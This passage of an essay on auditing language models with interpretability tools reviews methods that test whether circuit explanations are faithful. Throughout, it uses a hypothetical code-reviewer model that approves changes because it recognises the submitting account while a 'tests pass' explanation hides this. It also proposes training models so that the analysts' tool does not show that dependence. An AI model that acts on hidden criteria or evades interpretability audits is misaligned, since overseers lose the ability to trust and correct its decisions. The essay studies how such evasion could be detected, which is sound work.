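When the decomposition was repeated with half to four times the original number of subcomponents available, the number in use stayed about the same. Larger transcoders, by contrast, kept replacing broad features with narrower ones. The result is encouraging, because a decomposition that memorised its data would be expected to use the extra subcomponents. The adversary works against memorising for the same reason that the lookup table in the first section failed the strict test.

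VPD also splits the matrices that determine which tokens an attention head attends to, so its graphs can show why an attention pattern arises, while a transcoder graph takes the pattern as given. In layer 1, one subcomponent responds to verbs such as "is" and another to the word "it". When both are present, they increase attention from the verb back to "it", mainly in one head and less in another. If the code reviewer attended to the passing tests because it recognised the account, a VPD graph could in principle show this. But the graph's edges come from gradients, and Bushnaq and colleagues warn that gradients underestimate such an effect when a head already puts nearly all its attention in one place.

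These explanations leave out much of what the model has learned. On ordinary text, the original model had a loss of 2.71. When the researchers used the importance values themselves as masks, the loss rose to 2.99, a level the original model had reached after about 9% of its training.

The decomposition also withstands only a weak adversary. The divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps of gradient ascent, 3.8 after 80 steps and 40 after 320. If the original model were certain of the next word, a divergence of 0.83 in the usual units (nats) would mean that the altered model gave that word a probability of 44%, and 3.8 would mean about 2%. A longer search therefore finds combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents whose removal ruins the output.

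### Six parts or 150

Bushnaq and colleagues built attribution graphs with and without the adversary to see what it contributes to a single explanation. In one prompt, "The princess lost her crown," the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". They searched twice for the smallest set of subcomponents that preserved this prediction. The first search required the prediction to survive adversarial masks, and the second just applied the importance values as masks.

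| Graph for "her" | Subcomponents | Probability with importance values as masks | Probability with adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found with the adversary | 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |
| Found without it | 6 | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |

The six-part graph shows two real pathways but wrongly implies that nothing else matters. One short pathway carries information from "princess" that the next pronoun should be female, and the other responds to "lost" and suggests that a pronoun comes next. Nearly the same pathways are the strongest in the larger graph. The six-part graph would look excellent in a report, since it predicts "her" more confidently than the full model does and still works if "lady" replaces "princess". But other parts of the model promote other words, and the six-part graph leaves out whatever normally holds them back. It would be the same mistake to explain the code reviewer's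 approval by the passing tests alone.

A second prompt, "< u , v >", shows that ablating parts of a graph can give the wrong result. The model has to close the bracket after "v", and gives ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing the relevant layer-1 attention subcomponents from the full model lowers this to 0.015, so they are essential. Removing them from the 158-part graph, with importance values as masks, leaves the probability at about 1, so an engineer using this ordinary test would conclude that they do nothing. The probability falls to 0.021 only with adversarial masks.

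Bushnaq and colleagues think the problem affects much of the earlier work that finds circuits by masking. Their evidence comes from a few prompts in one small model, but it fits Drori's finding that a search that can delete parts can build a circuit for a task the model never learned. Even Bushnaq and colleagues' 150-part graph is incomplete, since the adversary lowers the probability of "her" from 0.586 to 0.443.

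### Why the adversary needs limits

A stronger adversary can also make correct explanations fail. Suppose 10,000 subcomponents play no useful role on a prompt, but interference makes each of them raise or lower the margin by 0.001. With all of them on, the effects mostly cancel and shift the margin by about $0.001 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.1$, compared with zero when all are off. But if the adversary switches off only the ones that raise the margin, about 5,000 remain that lower it, and the margin falls by 5. An explanation could therefore fail this test even if it is right about everything that normally matters.

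A test could require the adversary to choose a single ablation for a whole batch of prompts. Interference varies between prompts, so an ablation that does great harm on one prompt does little on the next. If the signs in the example are independent across 100 prompts, the best shared ablation lowers the average margin by only about 0.4. The effect of the familiar account would not average out. If every change in the batch came from a familiar account, its subcomponents would push towards "approve" each time, and one shared ablation could remove them all.

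The restriction also has a cost. An accidental connection that happened to decide one approval would escape it, just as it escapes other averages.

Bushnaq and colleagues don't have a full answer to how robust an explanation should be. They suggest requiring it to survive the ablations that researchers might realistically want to perform, on the data they might realistically want to use. That works well for someone who wants to edit a model, but an auditor can rely on it less, because nobody may have had a practical reason to try the combination that exposes a hidden dependence.

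Passing the adversarial test is not proof either, because gradient ascent can miss the most damaging masks. Bushnaq and colleagues describe their search procedure as relatively primitive.

### Features that change with the wording

VPD's adversary keeps the prompt fixed. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead test what happens to SAE and transcoder features when the wording changes but the meaning should not. They took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia and chose a target word in each, preferring words with many meanings. They then changed the text before the target in three ways, from smallest to largest: replacing one word with a synonym, replacing all the content words, and having a language model rephrase the sentence.

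They used the Jaccard index to compare the 20 most active features before and after. The index divides the number of features that two lists share by the number that appear in either. Two lists of 20 score $14/26 = 0.54$ if they share 14 features and $5/35 = 0.14$ if they share 5. The table shows the average across each model's layers.

| Model | Tool | One synonym | All synonyms | Rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
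| GPT-2 | SAE | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | SAE | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | SAE | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | SAE | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | SAE | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

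Neither tool is reliably more stable. The transcoder did far better than the SAE in GPT-2, and worse in Gemma 2.

To get these numbers, Ladner and Althoff recorded the model's activations on all the rewordings of each sentence and drew a box around them, from the lowest to the highest value of each coordinate. An adversary then searched the box for the point with the least overlap. Suppose two rewordings have the activations $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$. The box also contains $(1, 0)$, which neither rewording produces, and with hundreds of coordinates nearly all of the box consists of such mixtures. The overlaps therefore show how fragile the features are near real sentences, and actual synonyms may reduce the overlap much less.

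The same caution applies to their main example, a request about culturing a sample with laboratory equipment. Four of the eight most active features concerned biology, and the search removed all four. An auditor who read only the features might then have let the request through. The search covered a region derived from harmless substitutions, such as "somebody" for "someone", but no reworded sentence is known to remove all four features.

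When the features change, the tool may be correctly showing a change in the model. GPT-2 predicted a different next word for 21% of the single-synonym changes, so some of its features should change. A tool that reported the same harmless features for every input would be perfectly stable but useless. Ladner and Althoff therefore also measure how closely the tool matches the model.

### Bounding the error over a whole region

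Their measure is called δ-equivalence. A transcoder is δ-equivalent to an MLP layer on a set of activations $\mathcal{H}$ if the two outputs never differ by more than $\delta$ in any coordinate:

$$\left\|\text{MLP}(h) - \text{TC}(h)\right\|_\infty \le \delta \quad \text{for every } h \in \mathcal{H}$$

For an SAE, the comparison is between the activation and its reconstruction.

Requiring a match over a whole region catches errors that a match at single points misses. Olah's transcoder, which memorised the point $(1, 1, 1)$, has no error at that point. But if each of the three inputs can vary between 0.9 and 1, the worst case is $(1, 0.9, 0.9)$. The network returns 1 for the first number, while the transcoder returns $1 + 0.9 + 0.9 - 2 = 0.8$. So $\delta$ can't be lower than 0.2, whereas a faithful transcoder would reach 0. Jacobian matching has a similar purpose, but it compares responses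 to tiny changes only at points sampled during training.

No one can check every point in a region, so Ladner and Althoff bound the worst error from both sides. Any error found by an adversarial search is a lower bound. For the upper bound, a verifier passes the whole region through both networks at once and calculates a range that must contain every possible difference. This range is usually too wide. If $x$ lies between 0 and 1, for example, treating the two terms of $x - x$ separately gives a range from −1 to 1, although the answer is always 0. Verifiers track such dependencies where they can, but each nonlinear step still adds some excess width.

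For the SAE on layer 1 of GPT-2, the verifier could typically guarantee an error below 1, about the size of the changes that such inputs cause in the model itself. The guarantees were much weaker in later layers. Some of that is because the verifier's bounds are loose, but the adversary also found larger errors there, so the tools do get worse. Checking one sentence at one layer took about 1.4 minutes on a laptop, which is fast enough for an audit.

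Ladner and Althoff then retrained the layer-6 SAE with a loss that penalises the whole range of possible errors. This verification-aware training lowered the median guaranteed error by about 90%, and the average number of active features fell from 74 to 14.

The guarantee was very weak to begin with, so a reduction of 90% still leaves it weak. After retraining, the median bound is still about 50, for a box that typically extends about 0.7 from its centre. For a quarter of the sentences, the bound exceeds 800. The actual errors may be much smaller, but the proof doesn't rule out errors large enough to change a decision.

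The guarantee for the features themselves is also modest. The verifier counts a feature as retained if fewer than 20 others could overtake it anywhere in the box. Only two or three of the top 20 meet this standard after retraining. The others may also stay in the top 20 throughout the box, but this is unproven.

The method also checks each layer separately. Covering the whole model would require the range of outputs proved for one layer to fit inside the range of inputs assumed for the next. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the assumed range is still about five times too small. Ladner and Althoff point out that even if the ranges fit, a tool that matched the model closely could still lack a feature for something unsafe.

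### Proofs about circuits

A verifier can also compare a circuit with the full model, which is closer to what the engineer wants. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) place a copy of the circuit next to the model and use a verifier to check whether their outputs can ever differ by more than $\delta$. They prove two kinds of guarantee.

For input robustness, the excluded parts stay at fixed values, such as zero, and the input $z$ can vary within a region $\mathcal{Z}$ around the chosen examples:

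$$\left\|f_C(z \mid \overline{C} = \alpha) - f_G(z)\right\| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \in \mathcal{Z}$$

Here $f_G$ is the full model, $f_C$ is the circuit, and $\alpha$ holds the values of the excluded parts $\overline{C}$. For patching robustness, the input stays fixed and $\alpha$ varies over all the values the excluded parts can take when the model runs on inputs in the region.

The search starts with the full model and tries removing one part at a time, leaving a part out only if the verifier can prove that the guarantee still holds. Hadad and colleagues tested this on four small image classifiers and compared it with the same search using ordinary sampled inputs. The table shows the results for input robustness. Size is the average number of neurons for handwritten digits and the average number of image filters for the others.

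| Images | Ordinary circuits that were robust | Size, ordinary | Size, proved | Time per proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photos) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (digits) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the proved circuits are robust by construction, so the more interesting results are that ordinary circuits usually fail and that a few extra parts are enough to fix them. Results for patching robustness were similar. Only 33% to 63% of ordinary circuits passed, and the proved circuits were about the same size, but producing one for CIFAR-10 took about 90 minutes.

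The ordinary search took less than a second in every case. The search that uses a verifier is so much slower that it is far from practical for language models. GPT-2 small has about 37,000 MLP neurons, so trying to remove each one once would take almost four weeks even if each check took only a minute. Each check would probably take much longer, because the networks tested were much smaller than a language model. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models.

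The guarantee also depends on the region of inputs it covers. For images, small changes to the pixels form a natural region, but code changes have no equally obvious one. A test over a region containing only code changes from familiar accounts would miss the account's influence, just as ablation with values from such changes does.

### Ruling out every benign circuit at once

Hadad and colleagues also prove a result about monotonic checks, in which if a circuit passes, every larger circuit containing it passes too. This result could help against an analyst who keeps searching until they find a benign circuit.

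Ordinary checks aren't monotonic. In the approval example, passing tests add 3, a risky edit subtracts 4 and the familiar account adds 2. With everything else removed, the passing tests give a margin of 3, so that circuit passes. Adding the risky edit lowers the margin to −1, so the larger circuit fails. Adding the account raises it to 1, so the full circuit passes. A monotonic check would have to reject the first circuit because the second one fails. This requirement is very close to the standard that Bushnaq and colleagues set, in which a correct explanation must keep working whatever else is switched back on.

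With a monotonic check, the engineer could test a suspicion about the account directly by removing only the parts that carry information about it and keeping everything else. If the resulting circuit fails, every smaller circuit without those parts also fails, and no search can find a benign circuit that passes. Hadad and colleagues call such a group of parts a blocking set. They use blocking sets to find the smallest possible circuits and don't discuss audits, but the same reasoning applies to them. In the example, removing the account gives a margin of −1, so every circuit that passes must include it.

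The engineer would still need to know which parts carry the information. If the engineer missed some of them, enough of the account's influence could remain for the circuit to pass the test.

Hadad and colleagues show that a check is monotonic if three conditions hold: it combines both kinds of robustness, the patching region contains the input region, and any mixture of activations from different inputs in the region counts as possible. Real models rarely satisfy the last condition exactly. A verifier could allow all such mixtures, but it would then test activations that the model never produces, and might reject a circuit that is faithful on all the activations that actually occur.

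### Circuits that survive a change of examples

*Certified Circuits* addresses the fact that a search can return a different circuit when a few of its examples change. Anani and colleagues run an existing search many times, each time on a random selection of the examples. They certify a part as included if it appears in more than a fraction $\tau$ of the resulting circuits, and as excluded if it is absent from more than that fraction. Otherwise they make no decision and leave the part out.

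Suppose each run deletes every example with probability 0.9, and a part appears in more than 95% of the circuits. If someone changes five examples, the chance that a run deletes all five is $0.9^5$, or 59%. Those runs are unaffected, so the change can alter at most 41% of the results. The part would still appear in at least 54% of the circuits, which is a majority. In general, the guarantee covers up to

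$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

insertions, deletions or substitutions, where $p_{\text{del}}$ is the probability of deleting an example. Because the runs are random, the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence and not with certainty.

This method treats the search as a black box, so it works on larger models than the verifier does. Anani and colleagues applied it to GPT-2 small and to standard image classifiers. The language circuits had up to 80% fewer connections at equal or better accuracy. On unusual images, the certified circuits were up to 56% more accurate than ordinary ones. The main drawback is that every certified circuit requires many runs of the original search.

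But a stable circuit can still be wrong, because the procedure would certify any mistake that the search always made. Stability can even hinder an auditor. Suppose all the examples come from familiar accounts with passing tests, and the certified circuit omits the account. Adding five changes from unfamiliar accounts would make it possible for the first time to separate the effect of the account from that of the tests, but the procedure guarantees that the circuit would stay the same and still omit the account.

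### Which routes the tests cover

The methods cover different routes to a misleading circuit, and none has covered them all in a large language model.

| Route | VPD | δ-equivalence | Provable circuits | Certified circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation left in error terms | Adversary can remove them | Limits their size | No error terms | Not covered |
| Reasons for attention patterns | Covered | Not covered | Not tested in language models | Not covered |
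| False features or skipped steps in a transcoder | Uses no transcoder | Covered within one layer | Uses no transcoder | Not covered |
| Many weak parts left out | Covered if the adversary finds them | Not covered | Covered within the chosen region | Not covered |
| A circuit that depends on the choice of examples | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered for small changes |

For auditing a language model, VPD has the broadest scope, but the only model it has fully decomposed is tiny by current standards. δ-equivalence works on models with over a billion parameters, one layer at a time. It wouldn't catch a cross-layer transcoder that skips a step, because Ladner and Althoff haven't yet extended it to cross-layer transcoders.

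None of these tests checks the labels people read. In the VPD graph for "her", one subcomponent on the pathway from "princess" responds to women's names and to various scientific texts. Bushnaq and colleagues found that their automatic labels sometimes missed what a subcomponent did, including the labels for two subcomponents that mostly respond to a token's position near the start of the text. So a subcomponent labelled "tests pass" could survive every adversarial ablation and still respond partly to the name of the account.

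## What a convincing test would have to show

An adversary who searches for an ablation that breaks an explanation may find none because the explanation is right or because the search was too weak. The engineer can rely on a benign explanation of an approval only if there is evidence that the same procedure would have exposed a bad one.

This section proposes requirements for a convincing test. Researchers have tried most of the parts separately. The decoy cases and the bound on what an explanation omits go furthest beyond published work.

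### Better than chance

A circuit should at least match the full model more closely than circuits chosen at random. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, designed a statistical test that a circuit passes if it beats 90% of 100 random circuits on this measure. They tested two circuits that researchers had built into small models and four that researchers had found in trained models. The circuit that names the right person in GPT-2 small beat even random circuits with 90% as many connections as the whole model.

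The circuits did much worse on three stricter tests. The tests require that the circuit and the model be equally likely to score higher on any given prompt, that removing the circuit leave nothing that predicts the model's performance, and that every connection matter. Only the two built-in circuits passed all three, and the person-naming circuit failed them all. A circuit for comparing years failed too, and the researchers could delete about half of its connections without making it less faithful.

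Passing the first of these tests can be weak evidence, because a circuit passes unless the data show a difference between it and the model. Suppose the test allows a circuit to score higher than the model on 40% to 60% of prompts, and a circuit actually does so on 70%. With ten prompts and a 5% significance level, it would still pass about 85% of the time. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often their tests miss a real difference.

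Later studies have kept the random baseline. Bayat Makou and colleagues found 75 circuits, all of which ranked above 100 random sets of connections of the same size. But a circuit can beat the baseline and still fail. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), one version of a circuit favoured the wrong answer, with a margin of −0.28 for the right one. Random sets of attention heads had a margin of −0.65, and the full model had +0.55. Random circuits also don't always score zero. *Query Circuits* (2025), which looks for the circuits behind single answers, reports scores of about 0.1 to 0.2 for random circuits on two multiple-choice benchmarks.

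The comparison with random circuits is also unfair if the analyst searched for a good circuit but did not search among the random ones. The best of 100 random circuits has a probability of $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or over 99%, of beating 95% of random circuits. A fairer baseline is the result of running the same full search where there is no real circuit to find.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends running the same analysis on networks with random weights as a baseline. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond. Twenty random networks are enough for a test at the 5% level, because the chance of the real network beating all of them by luck is 1 in 21.

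Drori's nonsense pronoun task is a harder check because it uses a trained network and a behaviour the network never learned. For the code reviewer, the engineer could run the search for a circuit that approves changes whose author has an even number of letters in their name. If the search finds one as small and accurate as the "tests pass" circuit, the "tests pass" circuit is poor evidence of how the model decides.

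### Models with a known answer

To test whether a method gives right answers, researchers need models whose mechanism they already know. InterpBench is a collection of small transformers trained to follow chosen programs. In a LessWrong post, Evan illustrates the training method with a program that adds three numbers.

Suppose the program adds $a$ and $b$, then adds $c$. The inputs (1, 2, 3) give 6. If we copy the part of the model that should hold $a + b$ from a run on (5, 5, 1), the answer should change to 10 + 3 = 13. Training rewards the model for this with the middle term of

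$$L = d_1 L_{\text{answer}} + d_2 L_{\text{swap}} + d_3 L_{\text{unused}}$$

The first term rewards ordinary correct answers, and the last rewards the model for keeping its answer when training swaps a part that the program doesn't use. The constants $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ weight the terms.

The known answer may still be incomplete. The original method swapped one unused part at a time, and Evan suspects that this could let two unused attention heads both copy the real computation while a later layer ignored whichever output differed. If an analyst reported such a backup in a model trained that way, the benchmark would wrongly count it as a mistake. Evan therefore swaps each unused part with a probability of 50%, so that training often disturbs several at once.

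Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, used 84 of these models to test whether AI agents can explain circuits. Their benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, labels the roles of 163 parts. The best agent chose the correct role label from five options for 79% of parts, whereas always choosing the most common label would have scored 44%. The agents did worse at describing the roles in their own words, with a top score of 0.59 out of 1. The stronger agents usually started from reasonable hypotheses but had trouble testing them, a step on which an audit depends heavily. They designed incomplete experiments, wrote code that failed, or left the question unresolved.

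Success here may not carry over to large models. The circuits average 1.94 parts, and the agents are told where the circuits are. The training also penalises any contribution from outside the circuit, which discourages the weak parts and backup mechanisms that make ordinary models hard to explain. Khan and colleagues did try one circuit in Llama-3-8B, where the best agent explained 8 of 10 parts correctly, but it again received the circuit in advance.

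The scores also seem less reliable in ordinary models. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits found by automatic search, and checked how often the circuit with the better score on the usual faithfulness measure was worse at reproducing the model's behaviour on new prompts.

| Replacement for the rest of the model | Wrong preference, planted mechanisms | Wrong preference, pretrained language models |
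|---|---|---|
| Activations from other prompts | 8.7% | 18.0% |
| Average activations | 12.0% | 27.6% |
| Zero | 28.9% | 41.2% |

With activations from other prompts, the preferred circuit in pretrained models was typically only one or two percentage points worse. The two groups also differ in their tasks, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of planting a mechanism. But in a separate experiment with edited circuits, the score sometimes ranked a worse circuit above the planted mechanism, so an analyst who trusted the score would have rejected the correct explanation.

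### Cases with a decoy

These benchmarks test explanations of what a circuit does, whereas an auditor has to find the true cause of a decision when a harmless explanation is also present and easy to see. The closest experiment so far used the model with a hidden goal, but its investigators knew what they were looking for.

In a blind test, an organiser could train some code reviewers to decide by the test results and others to decide by the account. In the second group, passing tests would still contribute a little, so the graph would contain a real connection from "tests pass" to "approve". Analysts would receive approvals in which the tests pass and the account is familiar, and must say whether the tests or the account decided each one.

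The set needs both kinds of reviewer because an analyst who always found fault with the account would catch every bad case without being able to tell the two kinds apart. If the two kinds are equally common, someone who guesses has a 1 in 1,024 chance of classifying ten reviewers correctly.

The organiser can confirm the answers by changing the account on thousands of inputs. The analysts must not be able to do this, because they could then solve the case without looking inside the model. A second team could use only behavioural tests, and comparing the two teams' results would show how much circuit analysis adds. Some of the reviewers should also be trained against the analysts' own tool, with a penalty whenever the graph shows the account, so that the test covers training pressure as well as tool error.

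A blind test is only fair if the analysts' experiments can separate the possible answers. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, built two small networks with identical outputs for every input at a chosen delay. No number of input–output trials can tell them apart, but recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. In general, the average number of trials $N$ needed to establish a claim satisfies

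$$N \ge \frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the accepted probability of asserting a false claim, and $D^*$ is the average information per trial for distinguishing the true mechanism from the nearest one that would make the claim false. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $D^* = 0.1$, the analyst needs at least 30 trials. If $D^*$ is zero, no number of trials is enough.

For the code reviewer, $D^*$ can be zero even with full access to the weights, for example if the account acts only through attention patterns that the analyst freezes in every experiment.

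### A bound on what the explanation omits

An analyst can name a real cause and still omit something strong enough to reverse the decision. A simple bound, also a proposal, would rule this out. Let $E$ be what the explanation contributes to the margin, and let $U$ be the most that everything it omits could contribute in the opposite direction. If

$$E > U$$

then the margin stays positive whatever the omitted parts do, and the explanation accounts for the decision.

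In the earlier error-node example, features contributed 1.5, and the omitted part could add or subtract up to 2.5. The margin could therefore be anywhere from −1.0 to 4.0, so the explanation fails. If the features had contributed 3.0, the margin would have been at least 0.5.

The engineer still needs the bound, even though the error nodes pushed towards "approve" on that approval. Their total of +2.5 could consist of +6.0 and −3.5. The features alone couldn't have overcome the −3.5, so the approval would have depended on whatever supplied the +6.0.

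The difficult part is finding $U$. Suppose a transcoder's output for one layer is never wrong by more than $\delta$ in any coordinate, which is the kind of guarantee a verifier can give. If $e_i$ is the error in coordinate $i$ and $r_i$ is the effect of that coordinate on the margin, then

$$\Big|\sum_i r_i e_i\Big| \le \delta \sum_i |r_i|$$

With 4,096 coordinates, a $\delta$ of 0.01 and an average $|r_i|$ of 0.02, the error in one layer could change the margin by up to 0.82. Over 36 layers, that limit adds up to about 29, far more than a margin of 3 or 4. Real errors rarely all push the margin the same way, so the true worst case is probably much smaller. A search for harmful errors would give a lower figure, but it could miss the worst ones. With current tools, most graphs of language models would probably fail this test.

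An explanation could pass this check and still omit a second sufficient cause. Suppose passing tests add 3 to the margin, and the familiar account, which the explanation omits, also adds 3. Nothing lowers the margin, so $U$ is zero and the explanation passes. But the account alone was enough for approval. If failing tests subtract 2, the model will still approve this account's next change when its tests fail, with a margin of 1.

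*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses the term overdetermination for decisions with several sufficient causes. Its main remedy is a wider range of experiments. The engineer should remove the cause given in the explanation and check whether the model still approves. If it does, either another cause was already sufficient or a backup part took over.

### Predictions before the experiment

An explanation should also predict decisions that the analyst hasn't seen yet, and the choice of prompts matters. In the approval example, passing tests add 3, a risky edit subtracts 4 and the familiar account adds 2. Suppose failing tests and unfamiliar accounts contribute nothing. The benign explanation is that the model approves whenever the tests pass.

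| New prompt | Benign prediction | Model's margin | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same change, but the tests fail | reject | −2 | reject |
| Unfamiliar account, without the risky edit | approve | 3 | approve |
| Same change from an unfamiliar account | approve | −1 | reject |

Only the third prompt exposes the error. Someone who doubts the explanation should therefore choose some of the prompts, and the analyst should write down the predictions before anyone runs the model. Otherwise the analyst could see the third result, add the account to the explanation and report three correct predictions.

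He and colleagues registered claims about circuits in this way for seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. Before each experiment, they recorded the claim, the candidate sets of attention heads and the expected number of interventions. They certified 220 of 223 claims, and the number of interventions fell within the predicted range for 89% of them.

They also measured how often researchers would accept a false claim by testing candidate circuits on a batch of prompts and taking the best score. With 100 prompts, this procedure accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time, and with 2,000 prompts it still did so 16% of the time. On 100 prompts, a success rate near 90% has a sampling error of about three percentage points, so among several candidates one will often look better than it is. The method He and colleagues propose accepted no such claim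 in 3,600 audits of language models.

However, the certified claims are narrower than what the engineer needs. Most have the form "some set of at most three heads is enough", which can be proved by finding one such set. Proving that no smaller set is enough requires checking every smaller set. Ruling out all the single heads in a model took about a thousand interventions, and ruling out all the pairs took 100,000 to 300,000. Even proving that no smaller set is enough doesn't show that the model uses only one route, because a different set of the same size may also be enough.

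Predictions should cover the steps inside the model as well. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, state this as a set of axioms. They split the model and the explanation into the same number of steps and define a translation $\alpha_i$ from the model's activations after step $i$ to the concepts in the explanation. If $t_{1:i}$ is the model up to that step and $h_{1:i}$ is the explanation up to the same step, the first axiom requires

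$$\Pr_x\big[\alpha_i(t_{1:i}(x)) = h_{1:i}(\alpha_0(x))\big] \ge 1 - \varepsilon$$

where $\alpha_0$ translates the input and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated error rate. A second axiom checks each step separately. Two more put the explanation's results back into the model, either for everything up to a step or for one step alone, and require the final output to stay the same.

Checking steps separately isn't enough because errors can add up. If each of ten steps is wrong on a different 5% of inputs, the whole explanation could be wrong on half of all inputs.

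The first axiom could catch a code reviewer whose "tests pass" feature responds to the account. When a familiar account submits a change with failing tests, the activations would translate to "tests pass", while the explanation would compute "tests fail". But if only 1% of the test data are like this, the explanation still passes with $\varepsilon = 5\%$. Palumbo and colleagues tried the axioms on small models trained for modular addition and logic problems. They consider the axioms necessary but perhaps not sufficient.

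### A stated error rate

Palumbo and colleagues report a confidence interval for $\varepsilon$, and an audit method should have one for its rate of missed cases. Suppose analysts face 30 independent cases in which the account decided, and they identify it every time. If the true miss rate is $p$, the chance of such a perfect result is $(1-p)^{30}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/30} \approx 0.095$$

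A perfect record on 30 cases still allows a miss rate of about 10% at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take 299 cases without a miss.

The cases must also be independent. Thirty approvals from three trained reviewers might amount to only three cases, because a method that misses the account in one approval will probably miss it in the others from the same reviewer. Even if the method succeeds in all three cases, its miss rate could be as high as 63%.

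A stated miss rate lets the engineer calculate how much a clean result lowers the chance that the account decided an approval. If that chance is 10%, and the method misses 10% of such cases and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers it to about 1.1%. In the earlier example, which assumed a 70% miss rate, it fell only to 7.2%.

The calculation holds only for cases like those tested. Results from thirty small reviewers with a planted dependence on an account are weak evidence about a much larger model that learned the dependence by itself, and even weaker evidence about a model that tries to evade the method. Developers would need new cases whenever the model, the tool or the suspected cause changed substantially.

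### How strict the standard should be

Interpretability has no agreed standards for such tests. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. A third study found that each was partly right, but that they couldn't be compared directly because their methods differed. Lan and colleagues want a public platform where researchers can post replications and failed results, and gradually turn good practice into guidelines. Their first examples include running methods on null baselines, testing on held-out data and reporting cases where an explanation fails.

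*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to state what kind of claim they are making, how uncertain it is and which alternatives they haven't excluded. If several circuits fit equally well, researchers should report all of them.

One objection is that strict tests would reject useful work. The person-naming circuit failed all three of the stricter tests, yet researchers have learned a lot from it about how attention heads work together. The graph that leads from Dallas to Texas to Austin would fail any test requiring that nothing else affect the answer, because the model also uses a shortcut. Lan and colleagues answer a similar objection by proposing minimal guidelines, each of which needs a justification, and they warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour.

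The standard should depend on how the explanation will be used. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* holds that the right kind of explanation depends on its purpose, and it exempts exploratory work from its framework. A researcher looking for hypotheses may need only a baseline, since later experiments can correct a mistake. Someone who wants to change a model's behaviour needs to predict the effects of their planned changes correctly, but doesn't need to know every other cause.

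An auditor needs more evidence to dismiss a suspicion than to raise one. If a rough graph suggests that the submitting account influenced the model's decision, the engineer can quickly check by submitting the same change from another account. If the graph shows passing tests as the only influence, nothing prompts that check, and the engineer would need the full set of tests on the graph before relying on it to approve the change.
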